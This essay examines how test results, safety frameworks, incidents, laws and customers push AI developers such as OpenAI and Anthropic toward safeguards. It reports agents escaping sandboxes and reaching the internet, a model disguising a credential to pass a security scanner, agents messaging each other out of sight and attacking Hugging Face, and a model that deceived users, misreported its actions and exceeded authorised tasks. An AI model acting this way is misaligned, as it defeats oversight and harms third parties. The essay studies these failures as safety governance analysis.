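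OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and it sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help with making a known weapon, and a Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

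Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker might get around the refusals. Before each automated test, they set a score at which the model may have reached the threshold. A model that reaches this score does not automatically receive the rating. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the score against other evidence and can first ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model.

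OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model rated High. If the rating is Critical, it must also have them during development, even for a model it never intends to sell. Anthropic used a similar procedure in 2025, with the final decision made by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework. Both companies' frameworks specified in advance the consequences of crossing a threshold, but people still had to decide whether a model had crossed it.

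### Ratings given as a precaution

Anthropic made the first prominent decision of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. In one of its trials, people using a version of the model without safeguards scored 63% on a plan for acquiring biological weapons, while people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had. It had ruled out that possibility for every earlier model.

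The decision brought in classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model, including a rule that two people must approve access to it and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. In earlier research, a version of the classifiers had added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. The version Anthropic deployed may have added less, but the extra computing was probably not trivial.

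OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as High. It trained the model to refuse more requests and monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out those about biology, and a slower AI system then checked whether the answer was dangerous.

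In December 2025, Bloomberg Government (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model might present a High risk. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The safeguards included automated monitoring and limiting some advanced hacking abilities to vetted users.

The two decisions of 2025 are good evidence that a test result alone can lead a company to add safeguards, because neither company had just suffered a comparable public failure in biology. The 2026 decision is less clear evidence because OpenAI's leaders already had a public example of the danger. In November 2025, Anthropic had announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign. In all three cases, the safeguards were ready on launch day and neither company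 announced delaying a release to build them, so these cases don't show whether a threshold can make a company give up something valuable.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's August 2026 decision on its Astra model imposed a delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the past few days and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested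 this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only 17 days earlier, so some of its new controls would probably have come even without Astra's results. The wider monitoring is easier to attribute to those results, because OpenAI extended its general rule to every use of Astra with software tools, adding employees' ordinary work, only after it had decided that the model might be Critical. OpenAI later wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it had also encrypted saved copies of the model and required new models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend, before staff could use them.

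Further tests produced stronger evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

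On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

These access limits had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported that sales of AI for defence against cyberattacks were a critical source of revenue in OpenAI's view and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Customers in that market want the abilities that OpenAI restricted. But a Critical rating is also publicity for how powerful the model is, and OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it probably gave up some early sales and kept most of the market.

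### Results that held a model back

OpenAI also withdrew a model that a limited group of employees was already using under monitoring. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company saw behaviour during this monitored use that its existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

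In one exercise, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the exercise's own instructions called for a public submission, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published its work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. On another task, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and explained this both in its reasoning and to the user.

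OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. When staff replayed some earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

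Those checks did not protect the company's hacking tests. In its account, published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion by the model since the model's return several weeks earlier. On the same day, the company connected the Hugging Face attack to agents it had been testing under reduced safeguards. The withdrawal had made one internal deployment safer but did not lead to the same precautions everywhere.

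On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

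The faults arose partly because OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up on a difficult task. The more persistent model was worse at staying within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave up the launch date but, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

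Safety may not have been the only reason. An assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, and OpenAI might have held it back for that reason alone. The decision also came during the company's pause of its most capable models, after another agent had reached the internet on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in that incident, but the incident had probably made OpenAI's leaders less willing to release a model with a doubtful test result.

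Meta's delay is weaker evidence. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that Meta had held back its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security". The post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), gives no original release date and mentions no test result. Zuckerberg was arguing that developers could take such steps without agreeing to slow down together, and his account of the delay supported that argument. He also said that companies face heavy liability for harm and that people won't use agents that disobey them. Either concern could explain a delay without an alarming test result.

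### The finding of May 2026

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why OpenAI did not act on a warning in late May 2026, when its own team discovered that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first message appeared on 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access came on 26 May. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so the company had about six weeks to act on the warning. It had another chance on 27 June, when there was an alert and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Axios reported that responders traced the alert to the agents' message board.

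The withdrawal of the long-running model is a useful comparison because it happened at the same company at about the same time. OpenAI hasn't said when it withdrew the model, but the model had been back in use for several weeks by 20 July, so the withdrawal probably happened in June at the latest. In both cases, staff saw a model get around restrictions on its access to the outside world.

| Finding | Written threshold | Who had to act | Response |
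|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, May 2025 | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Classifiers and security controls at launch |
| Agents' messages and internet access, late May 2026 | No | Unclear | Training continued |
| Long-running model's evasions, probably by June 2026 | No | Staff overseeing a limited, monitored trial | Withdrawal, then a restricted return |
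| Security alert, 27 June 2026 | No | On-call staff | Evaluation continued |
| Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | Yes | Safety Advisory Group, then executives | Partial pause, monitoring, access limits |

A written threshold seems to help a great deal without being necessary, and it might explain the difference between Astra and the message board. OpenAI's framework lists the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards only as a subject for research, with no threshold. Its routine tests also apply mainly to models that the company plans to release or use widely internally, and the model behind most of the July attack was a research model that it did not plan to release. So the May finding did not lead to a required report. But OpenAI withdrew the long-running model even though no known threshold covered its behaviour.

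Severity explains less than we might expect. The first note was an agent's request for a missing file, which would alarm few people. But by the end of May agents were also reaching the internet, and the long-running model's best-known incident was an unauthorised post about an efficient way to train a small language model. Neither had caused much damage, but outsiders could see the post, which may have made it harder to ignore.

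The best explanation is probably that somebody was responsible for acting. OpenAI had set up the long-running model's trial to look for problems, with people watching and a way to suspend access. In May, a team saw something strange in a training run, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage still didn't know about the message board. A written threshold has a similar effect because it requires staff to report to a particular group and that group to respond. Responsibility wasn't enough on 27 June, though, when on-call staff had the authority to judge the alert but misjudged it. They needed to know what the agents' messages meant, and an instruction written beforehand might have told them.

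The evidence for this explanation is thin. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI gave its three outside investigators six days and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse much of it. The late-May finding fell outside the period they could examine, so the only public account of what the team saw is OpenAI's own. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the team warned anyone, or whether a manager heard a warning and decided to continue, which would mean the obstacle was unwillingness after all.

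### How much a threshold binds a company

Critics object that a company can rewrite its own promises. For example, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by certain employees with access to the model. Anthropic then announced that it had met the standard. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and, among other changes, stopped tracking persuasion as a possible source of severe harm. It announced another revision in August 2026, while it was still deciding how to rate Astra.

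Defenders of frameworks can reply that the first thresholds were guesses, and that a good developer would revise them after two years of testing. OpenAI also published a list of its changes, so outsiders could see what it had dropped. This reply is much more convincing for a change made well before a model reaches the threshold than for one made eight days before a launch, when the company knew which requirement would be hard to meet.

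The wording of a threshold can also make it weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level, but in August 2026 the company paused only the Astra work that failed its new requirements. That may have been consistent with the text, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company could do that quickly by writing them down. But a reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause.

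"Cannot rule out" leaves still more room for judgment. It lets a company act before it has proof, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra, but a less cautious company could decide from the same ambiguous score that it had ruled the danger out. OpenAI's advisory group makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment", so even a score above the threshold doesn't determine its decision. The public record also overrepresents cautious decisions, because companies announce precautionary ratings prominently, while close decisions the other way attract little attention.

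Two companies can also reach opposite conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic declined to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but outsiders had little way to check. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to defend its choice.

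A harder objection to answer is that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. It may even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, staff who find sandbagging are to either find a test that overcomes it or assume the model has the highest level of ability it might be hiding, but neither step helps if nobody notices the sandbagging. Models do reason about how their developers grade them. In July 2026, some agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had what they needed, because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got the answer.

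Two tests can also give opposite impressions of one model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test with tempting targets that models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued them in 56% of trials, while Astra, which OpenAI called its most aligned model to date, never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both results may be correct because the tests were different, but a company that ran only the first test would have missed a reason for concern.

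OpenAI responds by combining tests with limited, monitored use, which caught the long-running model's behaviour. This is sensible, although it means staff sometimes find a dangerous tendency only after the model has had a chance to act on it. Poor tests also tend to miss dangers more often than they raise false alarms, so they are a stronger reason to doubt a reassuring result than to ignore an alarming one.

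### The measures that test results bring

Alarming results have mostly led companies to limit access, add monitoring and tighten security, because the frameworks list those measures next to the thresholds. Companies have also changed how they train models. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in a set of attempts to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies have had more discretion over outside review. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but its framework requires independent evaluation only if the company thinks a model warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available. None of these results is known to have led to new protections for staff who raise concerns.

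The length of a delay depends on what would fix the problem. Astra's delay lasted weeks because OpenAI could add monitors, restrict access, and then declare the risk low enough. The company could not fix GPT-6.1 Astra as easily with safeguards, because the fault lay in how the model had learned to behave. The model needed more research and training, and OpenAI shelved the release without announcing a new date.

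## The case that only legal obligation moves companies

Some people who lobby governments about AI risk conclude that safety measures have to come from law, because a company can rewrite a safety framework it wrote itself. Developers know many good practices that none of them follows in full, so these campaigners think that making companies use what they already know matters more than further research. They also expect competition to keep any one developer from adopting costly safeguards alone, whereas a law can bind its rivals too.

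The campaigners also want enforcement because, if companies had to report incidents and write proper safety cases, outsiders could learn whether the known practices are enough or the danger requires stronger ones.

The claim that only legal obligation moves companies is too strong. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before any of the duties described below took effect. But it did not announce that it had delayed the model's release to build the safeguards. The claim is more plausible for measures that would burden a company heavily, and for companies whose leaders would rather do nothing.

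### What the law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that every developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers have more time to comply for models released earlier.

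Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have further duties. They must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, could not fine anyone for breaking these rules during their first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. For a developer with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage sets the maximum. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

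A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to meet the Act's duties another way.

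California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), the act's main requirements are that large developers publish a safety framework and update it every year, report incidents, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers.

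The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to another law firm, Steptoe. Employees can also sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns, and once they make an initial case, the company has to disprove it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the European Commission could start fining developers, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its second safety framework after the Preparedness Framework. The new document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one that the EU's Code requires. SB 53 had already been in force for almost five months, so the timing fits the European deadline better than the Californian one.

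When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. A comparison of the two frameworks mostly supports this claim.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
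| Biological thresholds | High and Critical | Almost the same levels, called Tier 2 and Tier 3 |
| Manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | A category again, without defined tiers |
| Escape from human control | A research subject, apart from AI that speeds up AI research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Reports on models | Test results at major releases | Also a decision every six months on whether to update |
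| Responsibility | Advisory group, executives and board committee | Also two named companies, one American and one Irish |
| Outside experts | If OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available | OpenAI "may" consult them |

The largest change on paper is the definition of severe harm, which now uses the same figures as SB 53, fifty deaths and $1 billion. It covers disasters far smaller than those the Preparedness Framework was written to prevent. But in biology, OpenAI did not lower the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required, since the new tiers closely match the old thresholds. The new definition therefore probably changes what OpenAI has to assess and report more than which safeguards it has to build.

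The European rules also led OpenAI to resume tracking a risk it had dropped. Its new framework covers "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. This is one of the clearest cases of a legal duty reversing a company's choice, but the change required little of OpenAI, which calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

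The six-monthly check is also less demanding than it sounds, because OpenAI promises only to decide whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It can decide not to update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts under the Code as similarly safe or safer. A serious incident can also lead to an update, after a new risk assessment.

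The framework makes companies, not individual officers, answerable for compliance. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible under SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU's Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes, so a separate group of directors now has a formal duty to ask about it. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes to the framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. A rule like this makes such changes harder to hide, though it would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4.

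### An incident in the same week

Events inside OpenAI that week give reason to doubt how much such a document achieves. The framework treats a model that evades its developer's controls as a loss-of-control risk and describes a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents. OpenAI also wrote that it ran its models in isolated environments, with outward connections restricted by default.

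Agents in training first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, two days before the framework came out, and the work continued after staff noticed. OpenAI had a written incident plan but still did not stop the kind of behaviour that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The framework may not have applied. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", when they might get around oversight. The agents' unauthorised internet access sounds like such a case, but OpenAI had no plans to release the models involved. If the framework did cover them, the staff who saw the problem either didn't know what it required or didn't think the incident was serious enough. A legal duty to have a plan can't ensure that the right person recognises an incident.

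### Anthropic's compliance plan

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers how the company evaluates and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy and had made many of these assessments before, so much of the plan probably restated existing practice.

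Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so its punctuality is weak evidence of how the law affects reluctant companies. Its reasons for supporting the law are more informative. Anthropic praised SB 53 for requiring transparency while leaving developers free to choose how to carry out their safety measures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) also quotes the company's argument that, under the law, transparency commitments can't be "abandoned quietly". A company that intends to keep its promises has an interest in stopping rivals from dropping theirs, although a company that already complies also gains from a rule that requires little change from it.

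The two companies' documents support the view that legal deadlines mostly bring disclosure, procedures for reporting incidents, and clearer responsibility. They don't yet show that deadlines bring audits. OpenAI says only that it may consult outside experts, and Illinois's audit requirement is more than a year away. SB 53 has also brought protection for staff, which isn't known to have resulted from the incidents of 2026 or any alarming test result.

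European law goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. In practice, however, OpenAI first decides what level of risk is acceptable and then judges whether a model meets it. The company promises in its framework not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high. Whether this promise constrains OpenAI depends on how the company judges the risk and whether a regulator is willing to overrule it.

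### The Commission starts asking questions

Some companies ignored the European duties until enforcement began. In August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. The duty to publish these summaries had been in force for a year. Some of the companies may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models, but a summary takes fairly little work, and the legal duty alone had not led them to publish one.

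The office also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, which is probably more accurate because he represents developers and dealt with the process directly. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received the August requests. This matters for the competitive argument because a rule reduces the competitive disadvantage of adopting safety measures only if it also applies to rivals.

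In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. The office had judged the information the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. KultureGeek reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. Both developers had replied by 24 November.

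On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents showed a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

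The outcome will determine what European law can require. OpenAI's most expensive measures in the summer of 2026 were changes to how it trained and tested unreleased models. If the Act doesn't apply to that work until a model has escaped, the Commission could punish a failure but would have little power to demand isolation or monitoring in advance.

### California's lawsuit

American states also turned to the law after the break-in at Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California served one at the end of September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

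The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that its research environments were secure and that its agents were closely monitored. The Attorney General has asked the court to order changes to the company's practices.

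According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI reported these cases itself. They are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

Still, the figure is good evidence for the enforcement view. On 16 September, OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Two months later, the state knew of more incidents than the public did. OpenAI may have been preparing to publish the others, but the state's investigation produced the total first.

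Bonta says the state got little else. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. His objection also bears on the competitive argument, because a court order against OpenAI alone would slow it down without slowing its rivals, unless the state pursued them too. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

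The state brings two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance, but neither is directly under SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report, while Bonta's central complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests. Even so, a disclosure rule may make safeguards harder to skip, because a company that has to publish its safeguards risks a claim for deception if it doesn't apply them.

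The fines could be trivial. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted violations differently, for instance one for each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The requested order to change its practices probably matters most, because OpenAI could not just pay a fine and carry on as before. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported in November.

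California had obtained promises from OpenAI before, without an incident to prompt them. In October 2025, after a year-and-a-half investigation, Attorney General Bonta announced that he had secured concessions over the company's restructuring plan, including a promise to prioritise safety. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) also mentions a commitment to stay in California. OpenAI badly wanted the restructuring, so the state could ask for something in return. But a promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce, and a year later the state was alleging that OpenAI had put growth first.

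### Whether enforcement came before the safeguards

Several of OpenAI's new safeguards came before enforcement, and the later ones have other possible causes, which suggests that enforcement was not the main reason for them.

| Date in 2026 | Legal step | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | None | First restrictions on research jobs |
| By early August | EU gains power to fine on 2 August | Two-week training pause |
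| 18 August | None | Announces wider monitoring and stronger isolation |
| 24 August | Alabama's subpoena; first EU requests (probable date) | None |
| 16 September | None | Promises to disclose more incidents |
| 20 September | None | Agent reaches the internet; wider pause follows |
| End of September | California's subpoena | Pause continues |
| 23 October | EU inquiry under way | Announces training without live internet access |
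| 16 to 18 November | California sues | Announces Control Room |

OpenAI announced the two-week training pause, wider monitoring and stronger isolation before it received any of these subpoenas or requests. The wider pause in September came after the first of them, but it directly followed an agent's escape. OpenAI hasn't said when it moved its training offline, so legal pressure may have contributed to that change. It announced Control Room two days after California sued, but its engineers are very unlikely to have built the system in two days. That week, the company also announced agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

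But companies can act in anticipation of the law. After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI's lawyers could expect investigations, and a company that had already strengthened its safeguards would be better able to defend itself. In response to the lawsuit, Pusateri cited such changes. Fear of liability could therefore explain part of what OpenAI did in July and August.

Legal obligation alone can't easily explain the difference between May and July, because the European deadline was already approaching when agents first escaped and the company carried on. The break-in made an investigation much more likely, so the law may have added to the pressure from the incident, and there is no good way to separate the two. A lawsuit that follows a public failure is also partly a result of that failure. The AI Act and SB 53 are better tests of the law's effect because lawmakers passed both before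 the incidents of 2026, and both had mainly produced documents.

### Minimum standards and unwilling companies

Sceptics reply that a law sets only a minimum, and often a low one. OpenAI says its own framework goes further than the law requires. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than the $4 million to $15 million that outside experts thought OpenAI had spent on computing to investigate the July break-in. A company that cared only about money might pay such a fine rather than accept a long delay. The European maximum is large enough to make the delay the better choice, but only if the Commission is willing to impose it.

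Governments can also postpone a deadline. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The first delay took effect six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared early for that deadline had spent money sooner than they needed to, and may be slower to prepare next time. The Omnibus did not postpone the start of fines for general-purpose models, so frontier developers got no such relief.

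A larger problem for the enforcement view is that laws also need political will. Newsom vetoed a stronger rule in 2024. Bloomberg reports that formal European proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, where President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The campaigners themselves give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which could screen orders for dangerous sequences at fairly low cost. A federal action plan mentioned this screening, but it was still not compulsory in mid-2026. If governments are as reluctant as companies, asking for enforcement only shifts the problem from persuading companies to persuading governments.

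Defenders can answer that the other triggers depend on a company's leaders caring about what they learn. A developer that runs few tests will rarely get an alarming result, and one with no safety framework has no published threshold to cross. A company may decide that a rival's public failure has nothing to do with its own work. The law applies to all of these companies. Meta, for example, could refuse to sign the Code of Practice but could not opt out of the Act.

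This is a good argument for having a legal minimum, even one that willing companies already exceed, but it explains much less well what has moved companies so far. Up to early December 2026, companies had provided frameworks, incident figures and answers to questions in response to legal duties and investigations, while the long pauses and new monitoring had followed incidents and test results. California's lawsuit could change that, because the state wants a judge to control how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which the company has so far decided for itself.

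## What business customers and insurers can obtain

Even without a new law, a bank can refuse to buy a model unless the developer adds a safeguard. The developer must then compare the cost of the safeguard with the value of the sale. People who hope customer pressure will work think a company will adopt safeguards to win a large contract even if arguments alone would not persuade it, because everyone in the company can see what the contract is worth.

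Demands for safeguards usually come from the buyer's security staff, who have to approve new software. They use a questionnaire to ask the seller who can read the buyer's data, how long the seller keeps it, and whether an outside auditor has checked these practices. A poor answer can delay or end the sale. Lawyers then write the important answers into the contract, so the buyer can leave or claim damages if the seller doesn't do what it promised. Many sellers get a certificate from an auditor so they don't have to prove the same things to every buyer. An insurer can also refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a safeguard is missing.

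In the rule from the first section, customers raise S, the penalty for going without a measure. Before any trigger, the case for that section's hypothetical safeguard totaled 10 and the case against it totaled 50. Suppose each large customer brings in a profit of 4. If ten customers refused to buy without the safeguard, the two sides would be equal, and an eleventh would tip the decision. If each customer had only an even chance of carrying out the threat, it would take twenty-one. Customers therefore have much more power when they all ask for the same thing and could buy elsewhere. If they make the same demand of every developer, they also lower D, as a law does.

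### The promise not to train on business data

Companies build OpenAI's models into their own software through its API, which lets one program send requests to another. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI promised not to train on data sent through the API unless the customer opted in. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models by default* (2023) described the change as a response to complaints from developers and users. In May, Sam Altman told CNBC that customers "clearly want us not to train on their data", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*.

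Altman also said that OpenAI hadn't trained on API data "for a while". He may have meant only since March, but if the company had stopped earlier, it gave up little by adopting the new terms. On the day the terms changed, OpenAI also opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers, so it had a new product to sell to the customers who objected.

OpenAI made the same promise when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, in August 2023. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) found that the default was still in place in July 2026 for the API and for the business, health and education versions of ChatGPT. It does not list the ordinary consumer version.

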